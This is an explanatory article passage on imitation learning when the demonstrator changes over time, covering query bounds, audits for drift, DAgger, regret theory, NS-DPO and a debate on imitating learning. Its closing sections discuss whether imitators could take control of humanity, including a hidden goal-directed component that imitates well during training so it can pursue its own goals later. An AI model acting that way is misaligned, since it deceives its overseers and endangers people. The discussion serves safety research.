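Christiano agreed that the sketch settled the question for deterministic humans. For people who act partly at random, he expected something like ε²/δ², which is again a million in this example. He also gave a significant probability to ε/δ being 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Cohen called the argument "very nice and short" but was less sure that it would apply to random behaviour, because probabilities can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum.

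Christiano's hard case can arise without malign hypotheses if the clerk may switch policies. The learner's list of models includes one for each future step at which she could switch. If these models all have equal weight, a learner that must not miss the switch has to ask her every time. Kosoy's rule doesn't help, because it saves queries by overruling small minorities of models, and the correct model is in a small minority just after a switch. Kosoy's safety assumption also fails here, because an out-of-date model of the clerk will approve people she would now refuse, even though it isn't malign.

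A later paper, *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023), shows more precisely what separates easy lists from hard ones. It studies an expert whose answers are noisy but come from one fixed model. For a finite list, its query bound grows with the logarithm of the number of models multiplied by the eluder dimension. This is roughly the length of the longest series of cases in which models that agreed on all the earlier cases can still disagree on the next one. The paper also shows that some dependence on a quantity of this kind is unavoidable in the worst case. Switching models can agree up to any date and then disagree, so their eluder dimension is at least about T, and a small logarithm does little to lower the bound.

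### A switch after the queries have stopped

Cohen and colleagues don't work through a late switch. The derivation below applies their top-set rule to Koolen and de Rooij's prior with decreasing switches, and is not a published result.

Let the clerk follow one of 1,000 base policies from the start. After some months the imitator has identified it, and the model "she never switches" has nearly all the weight. Consider a rival that is identical up to step t and then switches to another given policy. Under this prior, its weight relative to the leading model is

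$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{1000}\times\frac{1}{t(t+1)}.$$

The ratio's factors are the penalties for one more switch, for the new policy and for the date. Queries before step t don't change the ratio, because both models make the same predictions until then. So at step t, the rival is in the top set only if the ratio is at least about α.

With α = 10⁻¹⁰, that is true until about step 2,200, or five months of files. Until then, the top set at every step represents all thousand policies as ways she might act from now on. If approving, refusing and asking for papers are each very unlikely under some of these policies, the minimum probabilities are all near zero and the imitator passes nearly every file to her. After step 2,200, the rival models drop out of the top set. If only the leading model remains, the query probability is exactly zero.

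Now suppose she switches at step 5,000 from approving 90% of applications to approving 60%. The right model has a relative weight of 2 × 10⁻¹¹, a fifth of the minimum for the top set. Each query after the switch would add 0.45 bits of evidence in its favour on average, so about five queries would return it to the top set. The query probability would then jump to 0.3 or more. But the imitator doesn't make those five queries, and it continues to approve 90% of applications.

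None of the theorems is violated. The prior weight of her true policy, including the switch, is about 10⁻¹⁴, and Theorem 2 applies only if α is smaller than that. If the programmers choose α = 10⁻¹⁴, the value in the travel agency simulation, the rivals stay in the top set for about 224,000 steps, and the clerk would have to decide nearly every file for 45 years. A different prior over dates would change these numbers, but the weights of all the possible dates must sum to at most 1, so only finitely many can be above α.

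A late change is easier to catch if a recognisable event triggers it. When the prior favours short programs, an arbitrary date far in the future takes a long description, but an event such as the first application from a newly opened refugee hostel can have a short one. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves that the simplest event yet to happen for the first time stays simple for an extraordinarily long time, because its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A model that predicts she will behave differently after such an event can therefore keep enough weight to trigger a query at the right moment. This helps if a visible event changes her mind, but not if she reconsiders her standards without one.

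Lowering α is also useless if no model on the list describes her new behaviour. The imitator may ask her and still not learn how she now behaves, because the weight can only move to another wrong model.

### Auditing at a constant rate

The town can send a random 1% of files to the clerk, however confident the imitator is, and compare her decisions with its predictions. This check can reveal a change even if it isn't on the list. Theorem 2 still holds, because its proof allows a query at any step as long as the decision to ask doesn't depend on what the clerk is about to do.

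An audit can detect the shift from 90% approvals to 60% with a standard sequential test, which tracks the ratio of the audited decisions' probability at the 60% rate to their probability at the 90% rate. Each approval multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.9, and each other decision multiplies it by 0.4/0.1, or 4. The town reports a change when the ratio exceeds 99 and restarts the test when it falls below 1/99, which keeps both kinds of error at about 1%. Once she has changed, the test takes 15 audited decisions on average, compared with about 38 for a test with a fixed sample size. At an audit rate of 1%, 15 audited decisions take 1,500 files, or 75 working days, during which the imitator approves about 450 applications that she would not.

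If she hasn't changed, a test lasts about 20 audits and one test in a hundred gives a false alarm, so the town can expect a false alarm about once every 200,000 files.

A smaller change, such as a fall from 90% to 85%, takes about 370 audited decisions to detect, which at the same rate means 37,000 files and more than seven years. If the change affects only one kind of application, and that kind makes up a tenth of the total, it takes ten times as long to find as the same change across all applications, unless the audits concentrate on that kind. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) addresses drift confined to one part of the data when few labels are available.

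Constant audits also remove one of the imitator's attractions, which is that the clerk's share of the files falls to zero. She must instead answer 50 audits a year for as long as the program runs. If the town gradually lowered the audit rate, the time needed to detect a change would grow without limit. Detection time grows the same way for any learner that stops asking as it becomes confident, including the one by Plaut and colleagues.

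Recent theory offers little guidance on how to balance the two. Work on asking for help tends to assume a helper who stays the same. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025), for example, aims to save queries but assumes a single expert policy. Work on drift tends to assume that the learner receives a label every time. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) studies a yes-or-no rule, a threshold on a weighted sum, that moves at a rate Δ per round while random errors corrupt some of the labels. With unlimited computation, a learner can limit the error from drift to order Δ^(1/2). The paper's efficient algorithm achieves Δ^(1/3), and under a standard hardness conjecture no efficient algorithm does substantially better. Ignoring constants and other factors, these are 0.001 and 0.01 when Δ is one in a million.

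The cube-root formula can be roughly extended to audits. If the learner sees only one label in a hundred, the rule moves a hundred times as far between labels. Replacing Δ with 100Δ in the formula makes the added error about 4.6 times as large.

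## Can a learner keep up with a supervisor who keeps changing?

The conservative imitator can miss a late change because it stops querying the demonstrator. In *on-policy* imitation learning, the learner acts and the person corrects it in every round, so fresh labels show a change soon after it happens. The problem is then the old labels, which describe how the person used to behave.

### DAgger

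*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced the best-known on-policy method, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"). In the town, DAgger would start with a program fitted to the clerk's old files. The program handles a day's applications by itself. The clerk then goes through the day and writes down what she would have done at each point, given the money left at that moment. The programmers add her answers to all the earlier ones, refit the program to the whole collection and begin the next round.

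DAgger is meant to show the program situations that only its own mistakes produce, such as having spent half the money by the fourth file. A policy that errs with probability ε in the demonstrator's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes in T steps when it runs alone. At twenty files a day and a 1% error rate, that is up to four mistakes a day, compared with 0.2 if errors did not compound. With DAgger, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to T instead of T², provided that the demonstrator could recover from any single mistake with few further mistakes.

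Ross and colleagues tested this in a racing game, with a human expert supplying the correct steering. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track.

*RoboCopilot* (2025) notes that people find it hard to label actions after the fact, especially in robotics. Its operators instead watch the robot and take over when it fails. *I3L* (2026) used similar takeovers with three operators, who each supervised 75 attempts at hanging up a mug. Each operator's share of the work fell, from 16.1% after the first round to 11.8% after the third for one, from 34.6% to 19.9% for another, and from 16.4% to 14.7% for the last. The robot probably improved, but these figures would also fall if the operators had become more willing to let it continue.

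### Static and dynamic regret

The theory treats each round as a move in a game. In round i the learner chooses a policy $\pi_i$ and then receives a loss function $l_i$, where $l_i(\pi)$ measures how far π disagrees with the supervisor's labels in the situations that came up in that round. *Regret* is the learner's total loss minus that of a comparison policy. Over N rounds there are two common versions:

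$$\text{static: } \sum_{i=1}^N l_i(\pi_i)-\min_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^N l_i(\pi), \qquad \text{dynamic: } \sum_{i=1}^N l_i(\pi_i)-\sum_{i=1}^N \min_{\pi} l_i(\pi).$$

Static regret compares the learner with the single policy that would have done best over all the rounds. Dynamic regret compares it with the best policy for each round, so it is never smaller than static regret. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (Lee, Laskey and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car that is good at keeping its lane but bad at avoiding collisions, which can have low static regret because it does well on average. Low dynamic regret would mean that the car does nearly as well as its class of policies allows in the situations it meets.

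DAgger guarantees that its average static regret shrinks to zero if the losses are *strongly convex*, meaning that they curve upwards at least as fast as some quadratic. After roughly T rounds, in the situations it creates itself, at least one of its policies has a loss of at most ε_N plus a term of order 1/T, where ε_N is the average loss of the best single policy over all the rounds.

Ross and colleagues assume one fixed expert, but the online-learning theory they rely on lets the loss functions vary arbitrarily. The static guarantee therefore still holds when the clerk changes, although it becomes less useful. Suppose she now decides what share of the requested money to pay, from 0 to 1, and the loss is the squared difference between the program's share and hers. She pays 40% in the first half of the rounds and 80% in the second. The best single policy pays 60%, which she never paid, and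 has an average loss of 0.04. DAgger is guaranteed to do about as well as that policy. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, construct a similar example, in which the best fixed action loses T/4 more over T rounds than the best action for each round.

### A supervisor who settles down

Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2019), in *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor*, developed a theory specifically for a supervisor who changes. They had in mind, for example, a person who is still getting used to the controls of a robot. The supervisor in round i is $\psi_i$, a rule that gives one action for each state. The learner gets its labels from $\psi_1$, then $\psi_2$, and so on, but the theorem judges all of its rounds by the labels that the last supervisor, $\psi_N$, would have given. Theorem 4.1 states that

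$$\text{Regret}(\psi_N)\;\le\;\text{Regret}(\psi_1,\dots,\psi_N)\;+\;4\delta\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\psi_N(s_t^i)-\psi_i(s_t^i)\big\|\right].$$

Both regrets are static, and the one on the right is the ordinary kind, measured with the labels the learner received. The sum adds the average gap between the earlier and final labels in the states $s_t^i$ that the learner reached, and δ is the largest possible distance between two actions. The factor of 4 arises because replacing one label with another changes a squared error by at most 2δ times the distance between them, and the proof makes this replacement twice, once for the learner and once for the comparison policy.

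This step needs only a bounded set of actions. Strong convexity matters for the other term because it ensures that the ordinary regret of methods such as DAgger grows more slowly than N. By Corollary 4.1, the whole bound is useful when the gap in round i is at most some $f_i$ in every state and $f_i$ tends to zero. The extra term is then o(N), so its average per round also tends to zero.

Two cases with the clerk, worked out here rather than taken from the paper, show the difference. Since she pays shares between 0 and 1, δ is 1. Suppose each round is one day, and on day i her shares are within 0.2/√i of their final values. Over N days the gaps add up to less than 0.4√N, so the extra term is below 1.6√N, or 1.6/√N per day. This daily bound shrinks from 0.16 after 100 days to 0.05 after 1,000 and 0.016 after 10,000. It is loose, since a program that copied each day's clerk perfectly would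 have an average squared error of only about 0.0003 against the final clerk after 1,000 days.

Now suppose that she never settles, and that her shares differ from those of her last day by 0.1 on average, however long she works. The extra term is then 0.4 per day. A better proof could lower this number, but not to zero. If she pays 50% until the last day and then 60%, a program that copied her perfectly has a squared error of 0.01 on every earlier day when measured against her last-day share. The total grows in proportion to N, and no learner could have avoided this, because the earlier labels gave no sign of the change.

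A single switch on a fixed day adds a fixed amount, which becomes negligible as the rounds continue. The date of the last change matters more than the number of changes, as it does with the prior under which switches become rarer.

This theorem requires much less knowledge than Cohen and colleagues' theorems. The programmers don't need a list that contains the rule by which the clerk changes, and none of the learner's available policies has to match her. But she must label every round and converge. The theorem also compares the learner only with the best policy in its class, which may imitate her poorly.

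Balakrishna and colleagues prove a corresponding result for dynamic regret. It further assumes an environment in which a small change in the policy's parameters causes at most a proportionally small change in the distribution of trajectories (a *Lipschitz* condition). For instance, a slightly more generous program should run out of money slightly earlier, not set off a rush of new applicants. The curvature of the loss must also be large relative to this sensitivity. Under these conditions, even a learner that refits to the latest round alone has dynamic regret of o(N) against the last supervisor.

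The proof builds on *Online Learning with Continuous Variations* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which studies losses that change smoothly with the learner's own decisions. The proof splits the change in the loss from one round to the next into a part proportional to the learner's last move and a remainder. The supervisor's change goes into the remainder, which must add up to o(N). Cheng and colleagues' basic setting has no remainder, because a learner that repeats a decision must face the same loss again. A clerk who changes for her own reasons violates that condition.

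The supervisor in the experiments was PETS, an algorithm rather than a person. It learns to predict how a robot will move and plans its actions from those predictions, and it improved as it gathered data. On two simulated robot-arm tasks and on a surgical robot, the learner came close to the supervisor's performance. It was also much faster, averaging 0.29 seconds per episode of the simulated reaching task, compared with 24.77 for PETS. This is good evidence that a learner can follow an improving algorithm, but the experiments didn't test whether people's labels converge, or how quickly. The theorem also doesn't require the supervisor to get better, so a clerk who settles into bad habits also meets its conditions.

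Later work looks at how often a learner should ask for feedback when its supervisor changes. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) simulated an expert whose preferred place for a cup changed suddenly or gradually. Its method, ConformalDAgger, asked for more feedback than two earlier methods when the preference changed, and performed much like one of them when the expert stayed the same.

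### The cost of drift without an end

To allow for people who never settle down, Besbes and colleagues limit the total amount of change. For each pair of consecutive rounds, they take the largest difference between the two loss functions at any action. The sum of these differences over T rounds may not exceed a *variation budget*, V, whether the changes are sudden or gradual. If the clerk's usual share rises from 50% to 60%, the largest change in loss at any possible payment is 0.11, so a budget of 1 covers nine changes of that size.

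Their method is to take a learner with low static regret and restart it every Δ rounds. If G(Δ) is its static regret over one batch, the dynamic regret is at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{T}{\Delta}\right\rceil G(\Delta)+2\Delta V.$$

The first term is large when batches are short, because the learner restarts often, and the second is large when batches are long, because the learner keeps using outdated labels. With the best batch length and noisy feedback on the slope of the loss, regret grows at the rates below. The numbers are for 5,000 rounds and leave out constants.

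| Loss | Fixed target | Drifting target | Fixed | Drifting, V = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | √T | V^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 71 | 292 |
| Strongly convex | log T | √(VT) | 9 | 71 |

No method can achieve better rates than these. Besbes and colleagues prove this for convex losses by dividing time into blocks and choosing one of two nearly identical loss functions at random for each block. The learner needs many noisy observations to tell the two functions apart, and by the time it has enough, the next block begins. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) uses a similar construction for learners that see only the rewards of their own choices, and shows that regret must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3) for a fixed budget. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) gives a method that reaches the T^(2/3) rate without knowing the budget in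 advance.

If the budget grows in proportion to T, so does the regret of every method. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) reaches the same impossibility result by a different argument. To see why, suppose the clerk tosses a coin each morning and pays everyone either in full or nothing. A program that must choose its prediction before the toss can do no better than predict 50%, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every day, while the comparison policy uses the result of the toss and has no error. The clerk's behaviour counts as change here only because the comparison policy uses each day's result. Under the cloning theorem she would count as unchanging, and her behaviour as noise, because tossing a coin every morning is a fixed random policy.

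Cheng and colleagues point out another difficulty in applying budgets to on-policy imitation. Nobody can know the budget beforehand, because the losses also depend on the policies the learner chooses. With a fixed supervisor, the variation is zero if the learner never changes its policy, and can be proportional to the number of rounds if the learner keeps switching between very different policies.

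### Letting old labels fade

A restart discards all the old labels at once. *Discounting* instead gives each label less weight as it ages. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply it to language models trained on human preferences. In such training, people compare two answers to a prompt and pick the better one, and the developers adjust the model to favour the answers people picked. A standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), treats all the comparisons alike. The new version, NS-DPO, minimises

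$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x_i,a_i,a_i')\big).$$

$t_i$ is the time step of comparison i, and T is the present. The function h measures how much the model has moved towards the preferred answer $a_i$ and away from the rejected answer $a_i'$ since training began, and σ converts this into a probability. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 steps, and the weights add up to at most 20 steps' worth of data.

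The theorem covers a simple class of models, in which the logarithm of each answer's probability is, up to normalisation, a weighted sum of d known features. It assumes that the total drift in the true weights is at most a known budget B, that every time step supplies some data, and that the data cover all the features. With γ set to 1 − √(B/(dT)), the expected reward of the trained model falls short of the best possible reward today by at most order

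$$d\,B^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of comparisons. With a fixed budget, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. Since n grows in proportion to T, the formula also implies that the bound shrinks only if B grows more slowly than √T. That excludes anyone who drifts at a steady rate.

Son and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model, using simulated drift. In one test, one automatic scoring model produced the labels up to a certain step and another produced them afterwards. When most labels changed and the switch came late, NS-DPO predicted the new preferences up to about 20 percentage points more accurately than ordinary DPO. In another test, the data shifted gradually from United States survey answers to those from Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO's accuracy was above 60%, compared with around 55% for methods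 that ignored time. When there was no drift, NS-DPO performed as well as DPO.

They also tried adding the time step to each prompt so that the model could learn how preferences depended on the date. This hardly helped. It is only one experiment, but it gives little reason to expect that a learner will discover how preferences change if its data include the dates.

Choosing γ is harder for the town than in a simulation. In one set of tests, the formula for γ used the date of the switch, which the town would not know. The choice mattered less in a small synthetic test, where accuracy stayed above 80% for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97. The drift in that test amounts to a budget of about 3.1, for which the theorem's formula gives a γ of roughly 0.94, within that range.

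Discounting can also leave too little data. If the town used cloning to fit a program to only the clerk's last 20 days, the bound from the first section, with a million candidate policies, would be 1.84 out of a maximum of 2. That would guarantee almost nothing, even if she had not changed during those 20 days.

### The last clerk, the current clerk or the average clerk

Son and colleagues say openly that they treat present preferences as the most important. Every bound in this section involves a choice about which version of the supervisor counts, though often the choice appears only in the definition of regret. DAgger's static guarantee compares the program with the policy that best fits all the labels together, which in the payment example is an average clerk. Ordinary dynamic regret compares it with the clerk at each round, while the converging-supervisor theorem and NS-DPO use the clerk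 at the last round.

These are different people. The table compares three programs with the clerk who pays 40% in the first half of the rounds and 80% in the second. It gives the mean squared difference between each program's payments and those of each version of her.

| Program pays | Average clerk (60%) | Current clerk (40%, then 80%) | Last clerk (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% throughout | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
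| 40%, then 80% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 80% throughout | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0 |

The program that pays 40% and then 80% does exactly what she did every day, yet it is the worst of the three when judged by the last clerk.

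## If the demonstrator learns, must the imitator learn too?

On-policy methods keep up with the clerk because she keeps supplying labels. Suppose she retires. Over four years she became better at recognising concealed income, and she would have kept improving had she stayed. A program that copies her last weeks of work matches her on the day she leaves, but the gap between it and the clerk she would have become then widens. To keep matching her, it would have to learn from new cases as she would have, with nobody correcting it.

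In principle, the conservative imitator could do this if its list of models included her rule for learning. Actual programs use a narrower list, limited to what a neural network of a given design can compute, and researchers disagree about whether that list includes a person's way of learning.

### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that no practical system can learn by imitation how to keep learning. His example of a learner is the deep Q-network, a program that became good at Atari games by trial and error. A neural network picks the moves, and an update rule permanently changes the network's *weights*, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. It can go from random play to expertise without an expert to copy. Byrnes thinks people learn in the same general way over years of work. He distinguishes this from keeping track of new information,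 because this kind of learner acquires new concepts and then builds others on them.

Suppose we record a deep Q-network improving at the game Breakout over a million steps, and train a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict each next move. We then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. An ideal imitator that considered every possible program would go on improving for ten million more moves and find strategies its teacher never used, because one of those programs is the deep Q-network together with its update rule. A transformer can only converge to the setting of its own weights that comes closest to that program. Once those weights are frozen, only its *activations*, the temporary numbers it computes while processing its input, can change, and they would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to the teacher's weights. Byrnes thinks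 the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run it for millions of steps, which means running the learner itself rather than imitating it.

This amounts to denying realizability, so more data would not help. Byrnes grants that a transformer can imitate a few steps of learning, and that a copy might keep up with a person for about a minute. He also thinks language models are good at imitating a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying an established subject. But he argues that the models can't imitate the process of change, at least not well enough to carry over to a field missing from their data.

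He illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its *context window*, the text it can process at one time. Nobody has run this experiment, but Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the books don't cover or develop the subject further. A typical sentence in such a book relates one unfamiliar concept to another, and the model has to make sense of it in a single *forward pass*, the run through its layers that produces the next word. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication, and the number of layers limits how many such steps fit into one pass. A student with the same books would need weeks or months, but her brain would change as she read, so sentences that meant nothing to her in the first week would make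 sense later.

### Notes, longer contexts and reinforcement learning

Some readers objected that a language model doesn't have to do all its learning in one pass. Each word it writes becomes input for the next pass, so a long chain of written reasoning can contain far more consecutive steps than the network has layers. One commenter suggested that a model could write itself an explanation of matrices, and that its stored activations for that explanation could then serve the same purpose as changed weights. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, might train a model to write explanations that work for it and to try another when one fails. The commenter agreed that current models were bad at this.

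Byrnes replied that notes only make the textbook longer, because the same weights process them "with fresh eyes" on every pass. He doubts that any text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model with no prior exposure to linear algebra. Even if the student had her finished notes at the start of the course, she would still need weeks to understand them. He gave the same answer about a context window long enough to hold all ten million moves.

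The commenter is right that writing removes the fixed limit on consecutive steps. The remaining disagreement, about how much understanding a text can convey, is empirical, and the linear algebra experiment would test it. But imitation has another problem, because the clerk's files record her decisions and not the thoughts that changed her mind. A program trained to predict those decisions therefore has no examples of useful notes to learn from. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write such notes, but it would then learn in whatever way earned reward, which may not be her way.

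In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) trained small transformers on a task in which the model can pay for noisy clues before guessing a hidden answer. When the reward depended on the final result, the transformers behaved much like an optimal planner. When it depended on the immediate progress from each step, they behaved more like a rule that considers only the next clue. A pretrained language model with 1.5 billion parameters showed the same difference. Training on reward can therefore produce a network that uses new evidence well with its weights frozen, but how it uses that evidence depends on the choice of reward.

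During 2026, AI systems also settled several famous open problems in mathematics. These results weaken one of Byrnes's arguments, which cited an apparent agreement among mathematicians that language models weren't producing useful new concepts. They don't show that imitation is enough, because those systems were not trained by imitation alone. When a reader raised an early success of this kind, Byrnes answered that the system had used a proof checker to check which of its arguments were valid, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without one. We also can't tell from a new proof whether the system acquired new concepts during the work or combined ones already in its weights. And a faithful copy of a particular mathematician would have to learn as that person does, which isn't necessary for solving a problem.

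### Networks trained on learning histories

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, tried to copy learners directly. They define a learning algorithm as a policy that depends on a long history, so a learner can be treated as a fixed policy. They trained reinforcement learning agents from scratch on many tasks and saved each agent's record, from its first random moves to mastery. They then applied behaviour cloning to these full records, training a transformer to predict every action from the observations, actions and rewards before it.

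In one task, the agent has 20 steps to find an invisible goal on a 9-by-9 grid, and it knows only its own position. When Laskin and colleagues gave the trained transformer a new goal, it improved from one attempt to the next, although its weights stayed fixed. A transformer trained only on the records of finished experts mostly failed to do this. The context had to cover two to four attempts for the method to work well. In a harder task with an invisible key and an invisible door, the training data covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible arrangements, and the transformer became nearly optimal on test arrangements that were mostly new.

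It is less clear what the transformer had learned. To do well in these rooms, it only needs to search and then return to the place where the reward appeared, which is much less than a general method of learning. Byrnes compares such results to watching a friend spend an hour working out how to beat a video game boss, then beating it yourself in five minutes with the same strategy. Watching teaches you how to beat that boss, but it doesn't teach you how to learn. One of Laskin and colleagues' results suggests something more general. They trained a transformer on a game with ten levers in which the odd-numbered levers were usually the rewarding ones, then tested it on games in which the even-numbered ones were. It did nearly as well as the algorithm it had copied. But each game lasted only 100 pulls, and keeping a tally for each lever is enough to play it well.

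A better test would end the recording while the teacher is still improving and see whether the student overtakes it. Laskin and colleagues' experiments can't show this, because their teachers trained until they converged and ended slightly ahead of the student. Byrnes proposed a version with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The training data would follow AlphaZero from random play to a rating of 2500, roughly that of a grandmaster, and the test would be whether a frozen network could continue to 3500. He found no comparable achievement in the three papers of this kind that he read, including *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025), which replaces the transformer with a different type of sequence model.

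Laskin and colleagues count it as an advantage that their student learned from fewer attempts than its teacher, an effect they could produce by keeping only every tenth episode of the teacher's record. In a copy of the clerk, this would be an error, because a program that became as strict in one year as she would have in ten isn't doing what she would do. A town that wants a faithful copy should be pleased that models trained to imitate learning algorithms inherit their slow, gradual updates, although *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* treats this as a defect.

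Later work also found practical limits. In *XLand-100B* (2024), a study with a very large set of tasks, Algorithm Distillation handled simple tasks but had difficulty with more complex ones, even when they came from its own training data. Long histories also take a lot of compute to process. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026) compresses the older part of the history into a fixed-size memory and matches the original method's final performance with much shorter context windows.

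Theorists have proved that a frozen network can copy some learners. Liang and Lai (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* that a simplified transformer can carry out the updates of two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. They also prove that training it to mimic a teacher converges to the right weights if it starts close enough to them. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that a frozen transformer can follow any sufficiently well-behaved learner for H steps, to any desired accuracy, with a number of layers that grows at most in proportion to H. For a learner that makes a million updates, their construction could need on the order of a million layers.

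That is an upper limit, and some learners need far fewer layers. Wu and colleagues trained transformers to copy three algorithms and tested them over longer periods than in training. The copy of Q-learning deteriorated most. The other two algorithms keep running totals, and a network can add up a thousand past cases in parallel, in any order. In Q-learning, each update starts from estimates that earlier updates produced, so the updates must happen in sequence.

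Several commenters concluded that Byrnes had found a limit of transformers rather than of imitation, since a recurrent network carries a memory forward and can change it at every step. One of them reported a small recurrent network that imitated a lever-pulling algorithm over 50 steps and kept learning until step 100. Byrnes accepts that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its memory could in principle imitate a billion changing weights, but he doesn't believe training would ever find such a solution in practice.

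How much this matters for the town depends on how the clerk learns. If she becomes stricter as bad cases accumulate, a frozen network only has to count those cases to copy her. If she figures out how a new type of fraud works and uses that to understand later files, she is more like the student of linear algebra. Byrnes's argument is therefore a bigger problem for copying a scientist than for copying most of what a clerk learns.

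The town also has too little data, because the clerk's whole career is again a single example in the cloning bound. Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 careers for each of their room tasks, all from one learning algorithm. With a million candidate policies, 2,000 independent careers would give a bound of 0.018. The town could add other clerks' records, but only by assuming that all the clerks learn the same way.

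### Wyeth's reply

Cole Wyeth, an alignment researcher, thinks that a faithful copy of a person must be able to learn, and that imitation can produce this ability. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, he proposes imitating one person so closely that the result amounts to an emulation of her, which could then think faster than she does. Training would start from scratch and use recordings of her brain activity. The recordings would become increasingly out of date as training went on, so the program would have to predict her choices rather than read them from the recordings. Wyeth expects an emulation to drift away from its original unless someone acts to prevent it. He also writes that running one safely for a long time requires a good theory of how continual learning generalises.

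Byrnes objected that the plan fails with or without an added learning process. Without one, the copy falls far behind a person who can spend months getting to understand a problem. Adding one means the copy is no longer purely an imitator, and arguments for the safety of imitation stop applying. Suppose a program learns Pac-Man from people who are always nice to the ghosts, and reinforcement learning then trains it to raise its score. It will soon stop being nice to the ghosts.

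Wyeth answered that he wanted imitation to be the only training objective. The program would keep learning while it ran because people do, "by learning as humans learn". It might even change its own weights as it ran, using an update rule it had learned through imitation. In Byrnes's restatement, programmers write down a large family of learning algorithms, and imitation finds the one that matches the teacher. Wyeth accepted this description, and Byrnes agreed that the approach could work in principle. Wyeth first said it was "certainly false" that an imitation learner could pass the chess test, but changed his answer when Byrnes explained that future imitation learners counted too. He then expected one to succeed if it could play about as many games as AlphaZero did. Byrnes considers this implausible, both for chess and for people.

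Byrnes and Wyeth still disagree about whether anyone can write down a family of learning algorithms that contains human learning, and then search it. Byrnes notes that even fairly ambitious searches over learning algorithms choose among only about 100 bits of possibilities, far less than the information in one algorithm's source code. A rough calculation, which neither of them makes, suggests that data would not be the main obstacle. With 2¹⁰⁰ candidates and 2,000 independent careers, the cloning bound is only 0.074. But log-loss cloning has to find the best of about 10³⁰ candidates, and testing each one means running it through entire careers, so Wyeth's plan needs a method that avoids nearly all of that work.

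### The case that imitators are safe

The dispute affects an argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, by Michael Cohen, who worked on the conservative imitator, and Marcus Hutter. They claim that an advanced program trained to imitate humans would very likely not take control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had such control. A program that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and an advanced imitator should be a good one.

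Most of the paper answers six objections, several of which involve a part of the network that pursues its own goals. Such a part might support accurate imitation throughout training so that it could act on its goals later. Cohen and Hutter reply that if it only ever approves the correct imitation during training, "a rock could do that", and further training would tend to replace it with something simpler.

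Cohen and Hutter's argument is about a network that is trained to imitate and then put into use. If the town's program stays frozen after the clerk retires, the argument still applies, even as the program becomes outdated. But if the town adds a process that rewards the program for closing files cheaply, the program is no longer trained only to resemble a person, and the argument no longer guarantees anything about what it will become. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with agents that plan over the long term and are trained to be as competent as possible, which they do consider an extinction risk. The added learning process could make the program more like those agents, but we can't tell from their argument how much.

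A program that learns only as the clerk would have learned fits the argument better, but the evidence for it weakens with time, because her records can confirm the copy's accuracy only for the years they cover. Wyeth concedes that it may be hard to imitate a human faithfully for 1,000 years, since nobody has lived that long and it isn't clear what the right answer would be. A program that learns for years from the results of its own decisions also observes its effects on the outside world, which somewhat weakens one of the rebuttals. Cohen and Hutter argue that a goal-directed part would have little reason to consider such effects, because it never observes the network having any. Wyeth is more cautious than they are and suspects that imitation with very large networks isn't safe by default.

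### What a person's learning reveals

A demonstrator who is still learning can also make it easier for a system to infer her goals from her actions, which is the aim of *inverse reinforcement learning*. Giles and Chan compared such demonstrators with stationary ones who already know the task but choose somewhat at random.

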